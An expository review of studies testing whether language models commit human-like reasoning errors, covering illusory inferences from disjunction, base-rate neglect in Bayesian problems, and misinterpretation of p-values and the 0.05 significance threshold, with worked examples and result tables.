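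- Moon 2 is either visible or not visible.
- Either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, but this does not follow from the premises. The first premise is true whatever the facts are, and the second allows for only the asteroid being visible. Both premises mention a visible moon 2, however, so the shortcut favours that alternative.

Each model had to say what, if anything, followed, and the prompt warned that perhaps nothing did. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated the answers into logical notation without seeing the premises. A program then checked whether each conclusion really followed, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicted it. The main measure was:

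fallacy share = wrong answers that the theory predicts ÷ all wrong answers

The team compared this share with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Higher-rated models tended to have a higher fallacy share, with a rank correlation of 0.360, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The p-value was 0.0265, so if rating and share were unrelated and the test's assumptions held, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about 2.65% of samples.

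The relationship is worth taking seriously but fairly weak. A straight-line fit accounts for only about 13% of the variation in fallacy share. The p-value is also probably too small, because it is calculated as if the 38 models were independent. In fact, 22 of them came from just three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral), and models from the same company often share data and training methods. However, the rank correlation was also significant when the team replaced the Arena rating with standard benchmark scores or estimates of the computing power used in training.

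The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, with scores ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Higher-rated models did no better than lower-rated ones (correlation 0.004).

That is strange, since higher-rated models are better at most things, but the scoring may partly explain it. The team counted any answer that followed from the premises as correct, however uninformative it was. A model could score by repeating a premise, and it would get 100% if it answered "nothing follows" to all 383 problems. The score therefore measures caution as well as logical skill, and a capable model that gives more informative answers runs a greater risk of being wrong.

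### Do stronger models commit more fallacies?

The title of the 2025 version suggests that they do, but a rising share of errors doesn't establish that. Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Human-like fallacies | 18 | 12 |
| Other errors | 42 | 8 |
| Fallacies as a share of errors | 30% | 60% |

The fallacy share doubles even though the stronger model commits a third fewer fallacies. It has simply got rid of its other errors faster.

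The actual models didn't follow this pattern exactly, because the stronger ones weren't more accurate. A rise in the share of errors that were fallacies didn't necessarily mean more fallacies, because the number of errors varied enormously from model to model. The team found no significant link between a model's rating and its total number of fallacies.

Statistics on another part of the experiment can be used to estimate roughly how many fallacies some models committed. GPT-4.5, one of the highest-rated models, seems to have committed about 25, and a version of GPT-3.5 near the bottom of the ranking about 26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed nearly 90. The evidence supports the claim that a larger share of stronger models' errors are human-like, but not that stronger models make more human-like errors.

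The share of a model's mistakes that people also make still matters for auditing. The stronger model in the invented example is a better checker than the weaker one because it makes fewer mistakes of every kind. But if people fall for the same 12 fallacies as it does, 60% of its mistakes are ones that people make too, so a person and the model checking the same work would together catch fewer errors than their separate accuracies suggest.

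The 40.6% is a poor estimate of how often models reason badly in general, because the generator kept only problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. The shortcut fails on all of these problems. A model that always used it would do terribly here but could still do well on ordinary arguments, where the shortcut often works.

The models also had little room to reason, since the team allowed each reasoning model only 2,400 tokens of thinking and the example prompts told models to answer immediately. Even so, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini seems to have committed only about two fallacies. This is only one model, and it may have done well by being cautious, but the result fits the finding that reasoning before answering greatly reduces belief bias.

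The team excluded another strong model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because more than 20% of its answers caused errors in the software that interpreted them. The exclusion rule was reasonable, but a model near the top of the ranking has more influence on a correlation than one in the middle, and nobody knows whether Gemini would have strengthened or weakened this one. All the models tested are now well behind the best. If the trend has continued, most of the errors today's models make on such problems would be fallacies, though they may make very few.

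### How human are these errors?

Richardson and colleagues counted an error as human-like if the theory predicted it. They didn't give the 383 problems to people, so the result depends on how well the theory predicts people's errors.

Koralus and Mascarenhas's theory does well on short problems like those about cards, but the generated problems could be much longer. They expect that people who have to keep track of too many alternatives will often reach no answer, fallacious or otherwise, so many people might give up on the longest problems. HAILab has released the generator, which *Humans In Humans Out* presents as a tool for analysing reasoning in both people and machines, so someone could run the missing comparison between people and models.

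There is also some doubt about the matching step. *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* reports two experiments in which people's fallacies depended on real-world causal links between the statements, and not on whether the statements shared exactly the same content. *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* (2022) found that one group's ratings of the causal links almost perfectly predicted another group's fallacies. Richardson and colleagues deliberately chose objects and properties with no special connections, so their problems may tempt people less than the theory predicts. (Cards have no causal links either, though, and they fooled nine people in ten.)

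Hoek finds the parallels between several fallacies convincing but doubts that the theory explains all human reasoning. It becomes more complicated as it covers more cases, and it needs more than one way to interpret "if". A theory that flexible can fit known results without reliably predicting new ones.

Richardson and colleagues cite the effect of premise order as further evidence that models resemble people. When they reversed the premises, every model committed fewer fallacies, and the drop was statistically significant in 27 of the 38. People also do better with the premises reversed, but reversal removed only about 10% of their fallacies in the 2015 card experiment, compared with at least 20% of every model's and about 39% in the median model. The people and the models were given different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem considerably more sensitive to order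 than people are.

Experiments that directly compare models with people have found that models do better in some cases and worse in others. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found that models shared many of people's fallacies about syllogisms, but that large enough models overcame some of them and did far better than people on those problems. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related illusion, seeing patterns that aren't there. Most models were more prone to it than people were across two tasks about correlations and one about conspiracy beliefs.

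Richardson and colleagues suggest that the fallacy share may rise because stronger models learn from more human-written reasoning, including its fallacies, but they don't claim to know the cause. Their data can't test this explanation, because newer models differ from older ones in size, training text and training method at once. The share could also rise without any new copying of human fallacies. Weak models make many errors that follow no pattern, and as those disappear, the errors that remain will tend to come from tempting shortcuts.

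## Do models neglect base rates?

Suppose 1% of the women who attend a screening clinic have breast cancer. The scan is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of the women who don't. If a woman gets a positive result, how likely is she to have cancer?

The right answer is about 7.8%, but a common answer is 80%. People who say 80% have neglected the base rate, the 1% chance of cancer before the scan result is known. They have made an error of method by mistaking the chance of a positive result given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive result.

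### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H given E) = [P(E given H) × P(H)] ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H)]

Here H is "she has cancer" and E is "her scan is positive". P(H) is the base rate. The top line is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the bottom line is the share of all women who test positive:

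(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.00800 ÷ 0.10304 ≈ 0.078

Of 10,000 women tested, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So of the about 1,030 women who test positive, only 80, or 7.8%, have cancer.

The rule has a shorter form that uses odds, which is useful for judging experiments. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 99. A positive scan is about 8.3 times more likely with cancer than without (80 ÷ 9.6), so the odds become 8.3 to 99, or roughly 1 to 12.

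### What people do, and when it is an error

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches. One described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Some people read that the sketch was drawn at random from a set describing 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read that the set described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Everyone estimated how likely Jack was to be an engineer. *CogBias* summarises the finding by saying that people relied on *representativeness*, how closely Jack resembled a typical engineer, instead of the base rate.

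There is no agreed right answer for Jack, because nobody knows how many engineers and lawyers fit the sketch. But the final odds in one group should be 5.4 times those in the other. The starting odds, 70 to 30 and 30 to 70, differ by that factor, and the sketch multiplies both by the same number, however strong it is as evidence.

People's answers differ by less. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, averaged results from the original study and later replications. When a sketch fitted a profession, people put the probability that the person had that profession at 81% if it was common in the set and 67% if it was rare. The odds differ by a factor of about 2, so people do use the base rate, though much less than they should.

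Jonathan Koehler made a similar point in a 1996 review, and also questioned whether neglecting base rates is always a mistake. Outside the laboratory, a base rate may be out of date or come from the wrong group. For example, the 1% in the screening example is a poor starting point for a woman who went to the doctor because she found a lump.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different objection, which is that percentages are an unnatural way to present the problem. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, describes an experiment with schoolchildren aged about ten to twelve. They couldn't solve such problems in probabilities. With counts of cases, they improved from grade to grade, and the oldest did as well as adults working with probabilities. Some apparent neglect may therefore be trouble with percentages. (Counts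 also leave fewer steps to calculate, which may be part of why they help.)

Gigerenzer also defends shortcuts that ignore information. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, reply that ignoring base rates in medicine can lead to wrong diagnoses and harmful treatment. In the screening example, a doctor who treated every positive result as cancer would treat about 12 healthy women for every one with cancer. Neither Koehler's objection nor Gigerenzer's justifies the 80% answer, because the problem gives the correct base rate for the relevant group.

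### The first chatbots

The early evidence about models is mostly of historical interest. In March and August 2023, Talboy and Fuller gave several chatbots a version of the screening problem. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, used Bayes' rule correctly in March but got the problem wrong in August. Google's Bard got it wrong in March and right in August. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, got it right.

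Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models answered 10% and Bard answered 80%. Talboy and Fuller counted these as errors because the answer to the numerical version is 7.7%, but without numbers the problem has no single right answer. Bard's 80% is the detection rate from the standard problem, so it may have come from memory or from an earlier question.

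Talboy and Fuller's other test, about a shy, helpful man called Steve, has a similar problem. All the chatbots answered that he was probably a librarian. Talboy and Fuller say the rational answer is that he is equally likely to have any of the five jobs listed. Bayes' rule gives a different answer, because some jobs employ far more people than others and shyness is at least weak evidence about which job he has. The instructions also asked the chatbots to imagine being a human without reference materials, which invites a human answer.

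Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested a longer series of OpenAI's models, not on base-rate problems but on short questions with a tempting wrong answer. They report in *Nature Computational Science* that earlier language models made the intuitive mistakes typical of people, and that these mistakes vanished with ChatGPT. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, errors fell as the models grew, and GPT-4 got more than 90% right. If models simply became more human as they absorbed more human text, the errors should have stayed. But the questions were of a well-known type, so memory may explain part of the improvement.

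### Numbers to put in the formula, or just a person

Li and Rui separated two situations that the early tests had mixed. They first gave 15 models problems that stated every number needed to apply Bayes' rule. The best models of the time did better than people, while the weaker ones often misread the question or got the arithmetic wrong.

They then gave six leading models a variant of the problem about Jack. A panel had written descriptions of 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities in one version, and the reverse in the other. The model read one description, of a man called Jason, and had to estimate the probability that he was a computer scientist. The prompt stated the base rate but left the model to judge how strongly the description pointed to one field over the other. Since the starting odds are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other, the final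 odds should differ by a factor of 9.

When Jason's description made him seem like a computer scientist, GPT-4o put the probability that he was one at 78% if computer scientists were common and 74% if they were rare. These answers can't both be right. If 74% is correct, the other answer should be 96%, and if 78% is correct, the other should be 28%.

The required factor was 9 for the models and 5.4 for people, so comparing them takes one more step:

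weight on the base rate = log(actual ratio of final odds) ÷ log(required ratio of final odds)

A weight of 1 means the base rate counted in full, and a weight of 0 means it made no difference. The table shows the weights this formula gives for Li and Rui's figures.

| | Description fits neither field | Fits computer science | Fits the humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (engineers and lawyers) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
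| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

When the description was uninformative, most of the models correctly gave the base rate and did better than people. When it fitted a stereotype, nearly all of them neglected the base rate more than people do. The comparison is rough because people and models read different descriptions, but the models' answers changed too much between the two kinds of description for that to be the explanation. People, by contrast, gave the base rate a bit less than half its proper weight whatever the description.

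Changing one word in the prompt, from "indicate" to "compute" or from "probability" to "posterior" (the technical word for a probability after taking the evidence into account), could get the models to work through Bayes' rule step by step. They evidently had the rule and weren't using it. Their fault therefore differs from that of the undergraduates who averaged averages, who had no other method to fall back on. It is still an error of method, because judging by resemblance is itself the faulty rule.

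The correction was much harder when the prompt also left out the base rate. Li and Rui described a graduate student called Adam who seemed suited to agricultural and veterinary science, by far the least common of three fields. Models rated that field the most likely, and their probabilities closely followed their ratings of how similar Adam was to students in each field. This was partly by design, because Li and Rui wrote the description to fit the rarest field. They reworded the prompt four times, pressing GPT-4o harder each time to use Bayes' rule. It did the calculation only on the last attempt, when it used the right formula but the wrong base rate. It used 10% to 30% for a field that it put at 2% to 4% when asked separately.

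### What the written reasoning looks like

Reasoning models write out their steps, so researchers can see which method they use. Araya tried a children's puzzle about a card hidden in one of three books, one of which is next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The task is to work out where the card is, given that the cat says the card is not next to it.

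The cat is usually honest, but when it says the card is elsewhere, it is probably lying. In 90 of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat, and the cat denies it in 18 of them. In the other 10, the card is elsewhere, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. So the cat says the card is elsewhere 27 times, and it is lying in 18 of them.

Models sometimes reached opposite answers to this puzzle. None spontaneously counted cases as in the last paragraph. They used symbols and probabilities instead, and kept returning to them even when prompted to use counts. Their reasoning looks more like that of people with mathematical training than that of a child with a box of blocks. Araya cites research in which many people who had learned formal probability also avoided counts, although counts would have helped them.

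Another apparent success is weak evidence that models use base rates. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them recently performed surgery. The models' estimates of who was the doctor were close to what Bayes' rule required, though the models then condemned a person who reasoned in the same way. But in at least 99% of trials the models also said that nurses never perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and a model could give the right answer without using base rates.

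### Rational beliefs, human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from 2022 to 2024 a wider set of questions from psychology. Ten were about beliefs, including the problem about Jack, and six were about preferences. Each model answered every question 100 times, and the researchers sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other.

One preference question presents the same choice in two ways. In the first, you have received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must either give back $500 or toss a coin to decide whether you give back $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made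 the same choices as most people every time.

The same models were mostly rational about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Compared with older models, the advanced ones were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer a belief question rationally but 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger training sets help with beliefs and that training on human feedback makes preferences more human, but they didn't test either idea.

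So "models are becoming more human" and "models are becoming more rational" can both be true. The belief questions matter more to an auditor, because answering 80% misstates what the scan shows, while preferring certainty doesn't misstate the evidence.

On the Jack problem, GPT-4 was rational 100% of the time in Bini and colleagues' study, but it almost ignored the base rate on a nearly identical problem in Li and Rui's. The most likely explanation is the layout of the prompts. Bini and colleagues put both versions in a single prompt, first with 70 engineers and then with 30. Only the base rate changed, which is a strong hint that it matters. Li and Rui's prompts gave one base rate at a time, as real cases do. Even with the hint, Claude 3 Opus was never rational on this question, although only 10% of its answers were human-like and the rest were wrong in some other way.

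### Knowing the rule or knowing the problem

Many of the ten belief questions are famous, and Bini and colleagues used them almost word for word. One asks how likely it is that Linda, a former student activist, is a bank teller, and textbooks have discussed it for decades. A model that answers it correctly may understand probability, or it may already know the question.

Part of the same study asked models to forecast newly generated series of numbers, so they couldn't rely on remembered answers. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. People tend to expect too much of the latest value to carry over and so give too little weight to the long-run average, a mistake closely related to base-rate neglect. The three larger models tested were about right when forecasting one step ahead. The smaller models made the human mistake, and so did the larger ones when forecasting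 five steps ahead.

Researchers can also test this by disguising a famous problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested 16 versions of recent models, half of them with reasoning switched on. The models averaged 96% on 50 ordinary textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive probability problems, many of them disguised classics. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive set, at 84%. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous puzzles in their original form. When the researchers kept the structure but changed the story, performance fell by more than 20% on average, and the models without reasoning did worst.

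The most revealing case was a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a very valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary one.

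Out of 300 such games, the contestant first picks the valuable sheep in 100, and the host then has to show the ordinary one. In another 100, the contestant picks the ordinary sheep and the host has to show the valuable one, which isn't what happened. In the last 100, the contestant picks the car, and the host shows the ordinary sheep in about 50. That leaves about 150 games that match what happened, and the contestant has the valuable sheep in 100 of them. The right choice is therefore to stay, but several models said to switch.

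This is hard to explain unless those models recognised the problem and recited the answer. The average fall is weaker evidence, because a new story can be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to memory, and 20 problems isn't many. But some of the stronger models recognised the problems despite the disguises, so the test may also understate how much they rely on recognition.

### New problems, current models

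Previously unpublished problems are a cleaner test, and current models do very well on them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 24 new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. For a test with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the right answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the base rate very nearly its full weight and made only small errors. So did Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. The scores were so high that Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests of base-rate neglect.

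*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) lists base-rate neglect among the biases that persist across generations of models. Jhang's results show that the best models no longer neglect base rates in problems that state the numbers clearly. The scenarios were new, so the models can't have remembered the answers. They may have recognised the type of problem, but recognising that a problem calls for Bayes' rule and then applying it correctly is most of what it means to know the rule.

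When Jhang put the numbers into short stories and asked for a single estimate, four models without reasoning missed the right answer by 11 to 26 percentage points on average. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, missed by 0.07 points. Qwen3-8B had the largest error of the four, even though it had done so well on the clearly laid out problems. Some of the error may come from Jhang's unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13. But Qwen3-8B did even worse on the ordinary 0 to 100 scale, where its single estimates missed by about 37 points.

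On that scale, Qwen3-8B gave 32 answers across several ways of asking, and 14 matched one of the three percentages in the story. Talboy and Fuller describe the same habit in people, who often answer a screening problem with the base rate or the detection rate. Jhang warns that a match doesn't prove the model copied the number, and the test used only eight stories.

The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. In a later experiment with four models, asking them to do the arithmetic in steps cut the average error from about 5 points to less than 1. In the earlier experiment, Jhang had asked for a starting estimate, then an adjustment for the evidence, then a final figure, which increased the error in three of the four models without reasoning. Writing down steps helps if they are the steps of Bayes' rule, but adjusting a first guess up or down is a different method that works poorly.

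Reasoning also helps when evidence arrives bit by bit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) had models play games, such as twenty questions, that required them to keep updating the probabilities of many possible answers. Without reasoning, the models' updates lowered success rates by at least 30% compared with correct updates. With reasoning, their updates in twenty questions were much closer to Bayes' rule, and modern reasoning models nearly matched it.

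Whether the strongest models neglect base rates therefore depends less on whether they know the rule than on whether something prompts them to use it. All of Jhang's problems state the base rate. But a research paper on a new test for a rare disease may give the test's detection rate and omit the disease's prevalence. An auditor then has to notice that the base rate is missing and find a good value for it, which is where GPT-4o went wrong with Adam.

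## Do models misread p-values and statistical significance as researchers do?

Researchers want to know how likely it is that a treatment works, but the p-value they usually report doesn't measure that. Similarly, a scan's detection rate isn't the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Many researchers misread p-values, including some who teach statistics.

### What a p-value says

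A *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect and the test's assumptions held. The assumption that there is no real effect is called the *null hypothesis*. Suppose 52% of patients recover on drug A and 44% on drug B, with a p-value of 0.01. If the drugs were equally good, only about 1% of trials like this one would show a gap of 8 percentage points or more in either direction.

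The calculation assumes that the drugs are equally good, so it can't show how likely that is. Concluding that there is a 1% chance that they are equally good is a tempting mistake, much like answering 80% in the screening problem.

*The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) uses an HIV test to show how far a p-value can be from the probability of the null hypothesis. About 1 in 10,000 people with no known risk factor has the virus. The test is positive for 99.9% of infected people and for 0.01% of everyone else. If the null hypothesis is that a person isn't infected, a positive result has a p-value of 0.0001, which looks like overwhelming evidence of infection. But among 10,000 people, the one who has the virus will almost certainly test positive, and so will about one of the 9,999 who don't. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 50% chance of being infected.

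A p-value also depends on the test's other assumptions, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If doctors gave drug A to the healthier patients, the p-value could be tiny even though the drugs were equally good.

In a 2016 statement quoted in *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016), the American Statistical Association (ASA) warned that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and that a large p-value isn't evidence for it. For example, a small trial of an effective drug can easily produce a large p-value.

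### Six false statements

Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, tested how well psychologists at six German universities understood statistical significance. They gave the psychologists a description of an experiment with a treatment group and a control group of about 20 people each, and a p-value of 0.01. They then asked which of six statements followed, and warned that perhaps none did. All six are false. The table shows the percentage of each group of participants that accepted each statement, as Gigerenzer and colleagues report it.

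| Statement | Students (44) | Lecturers who didn't teach statistics (39) | Statistics teachers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have absolutely disproved the null hypothesis | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| You have absolutely proved that there is a difference | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| You can deduce the probability that there is a difference | 59 | 33 | 33 |
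| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are wrong | 68 | 67 | 73 |
| If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 |

None of the 44 students rejected all six statements. Only 4 of the 39 lecturers and 6 of the 30 statistics teachers did. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) gives the average number that each group correctly marked as false: 3.5 for students, 4.0 for lecturers and 4.1 for statistics teachers, so years of teaching the subject seem to have raised the average by only about half a statement.

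The two statements that claim proof are the easiest to reject, because a significance test gives only probabilities. The error in the most popular statement is harder to spot. Someone who rejects the null hypothesis is wrong only if it is true, so the probability of being wrong is the same as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The statement about repeating the experiment is also far from correct. Even if the true effect were equal to the observed one, a repeat would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 73% of the time.

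(The question itself contains a slip. It gives the test's "degrees of freedom", which depend on the sample size, as 18, but two groups of 20 should give 38. This doesn't affect the answers.)

Misreading a p-value is an error of method because the person applies a wrong rule to interpret a number, such as 0.01, that the software calculated correctly.

Warnings don't do much to correct misreadings of p-values. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Falk and Greenbaum, who had Israeli students read a classic article about these mistakes and added "none of the statements is correct" to the options. Only 13% chose that option, which was the right answer.

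Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022) still found these mistakes among the doctoral students, statisticians and epidemiologists surveyed in *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*. In *Not a panacea*, medical students accepted an average of 1.8 to 2.9 of six false statements, depending on which research abstract they had read and how much detail it gave. The German students had accepted 2.5.

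### A line at 0.05

Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, though some also use a threshold of 0.10. *Dichotomisation* means treating results on either side of such a threshold as different in kind, typically by concluding that there is an effect if the p-value is below the threshold and no effect if it is above.

Converting p-values into *S-values*, as *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) recommends, shows how little the evidence changes at the 0.05 threshold. An S-value is the negative logarithm of the p-value. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. A p-value of 0.01 is as surprising as 6.64 heads in a row, 0.049 as 4.35 and 0.051 as 4.29. The evidence therefore falls by more than two tosses between 0.01 and 0.049, but by only about a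 twentieth of a toss between 0.049 and 0.051.

Thresholds have a proper use. A drug regulator may set a cut-off in advance and stick to it, because that limits how often it will approve useless drugs in the long run. But missing the cut-off doesn't show that a drug is useless, or that the trial conflicts with an earlier one that met it.

### Testing the threshold on language models

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, gave language models three questions that McShane and Gal had earlier given to researchers:

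- **Description.** Cancer patients who wrote every day about their blessings lived for 8.2 months on average after diagnosis. Those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived for 7.5. Was the first group's average longer, shorter or no different, or can't this be determined?
- **Prediction.** In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. Is a new patient from the same population more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on drug A, or can't this be determined?
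- **Decision.** After the same trial, would you advise doctors to prescribe drug A or drug B, or would you advise that there is no difference?

The answer that favours the group or drug with the better result always counted as correct. Only the p-value changed, taking ten values that included 0.049 and 0.051 to test the 0.05 threshold, and 0.099 and 0.101 to test the 0.10 threshold.

The team ran each version 100 times on each of 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August and September 2024, and later added OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 at p-values of 0.049, 0.051 and 0.101, in that order.

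| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100, 94, 79 | 100, 31, 0 | 100, 99, 36 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100, 100, 90 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 1, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | 98, 97, 12 | 100, 4, 0 | 100, 63, 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100, 100, 8 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 7, 0 |
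| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 100, 100, 99 | 75, 23, 7 | 71, 25, 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 99, 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100, 2, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 80, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100, 100, 0 | 100, 93, 0 | 100, 1, 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| o3-mini | 100, 94, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 18, 0 |

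The prediction question gave the clearest result. On average, the models other than o3-mini favoured drug A in 99% of trials when the p-value was 0.01, 98% when it was 0.049 and 29% when it was 0.051.

This pattern is odd given the sample sizes that the p-values imply. With equal groups and a standard test, the two recovery rates give a p-value of 0.01 if about 517 patients took each drug, 0.049 if about 302 did and 0.051 if about 297 did. The answers stayed almost the same between 0.01 and 0.049, a difference of about 215 patients per group, but most of them reversed between 0.049 and 0.051, a difference of about five.

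On average, the models followed the pattern that McShane and Gal had found in researchers, who were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05. Above 0.05, both researchers and models did better when the question asked for a decision than when it asked for a prediction. The models' average score fell by 69 points on the prediction question when the p-value rose above 0.05, and by 38 points on the decision question.

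Individual models behaved less like people. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling far more on the decision question than on the description question. The wording of the description question also affected models more than it had affected researchers. The scores in the table are for a version that didn't specify which patients it was about. When every option began with a reminder that it referred only to the people in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in all 100 trials at each p-value in the table. Without the reminder, it probably interpreted the question as being about patients in general.

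That explanation doesn't justify Claude 3 Sonnet's answer that the groups were "no different", which it gave in 1,566 of its 3,000 trials without the reminder. The groups averaged 8.2 and 7.5 months. Even as a claim about patients in general, "no different" is the classic mistake of taking a large p-value as proof of no effect.

Some results fit no rule that a person would follow. With the reminder, Claude 3 Opus was right 100 times at a p-value of 0.049, 41 times at 0.051 and 72 times at 0.101. It therefore said more often that 8.2 is more than 7.5 at 0.101 than at 0.051, although the evidence was weaker.

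Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored 100 throughout the table. This may not show a better grasp of statistics, because the correct option was the same at every p-value, so a model that ignored p-values could also have scored 100.

### The warning that didn't help

The team also tried adding the ASA's advice to the prompt, either all six principles from its 2016 statement or only the third, which says not to base a conclusion solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. They expected this to help. The next table gives the average number of correct answers to the prediction question for the 12 original models, calculated from the counts in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*.

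| Advice in the prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | Fall across 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 29 | 69 |
| All six principles | 97 | 87 | 5 | 82 |
| Third principle only | 88 | 73 | 13 | 60 |

McShane and colleagues conclude that the advice didn't help and arguably made things worse. With all six principles, the drop in correct answers across the 0.05 threshold grew. Claude 3 Haiku had always favoured drug A without the principles. With them, it still gave 100 correct answers at a p-value of 0.049 but went from 100 to 0 at 0.051, so it began treating 0.05 as a threshold despite the warning.

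The third principle on its own had a more mixed effect. With it, models favoured drug A less often at every p-value, and the average fall across 0.05 shrank a little. In the most extreme case, Gemini 1.5 Pro never favoured drug A at any of the five p-values in the published tables, answering "cannot be determined" each time. The researchers call this inexplicable, but it is at least consistent, and someone who had just read that p-values make poor evidence might well give the same answer.

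The researchers suggest that the principles may simply have drawn the models' attention to p-values and significance. Warnings often fail with people too, as with the Israeli students who read an article about these mistakes and went on making them.

### When "cannot be determined" is a fair answer

Whether the advice made the models worse depends on whether drug A is the only right answer to the prediction question. McShane and colleagues say it is, from a Bayesian point of view.

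Their argument starts with a *flat prior*, which treats every possible difference between the drugs as equally likely before the trial. After the trial, the probabilities of the possible differences form a bell curve centred on the observed gap of 8 points. The part of the curve below zero is the probability that drug B is better. It has the same area as one of the two tails that make up the p-value, so:

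probability that drug A is better = 1 − p ÷ 2

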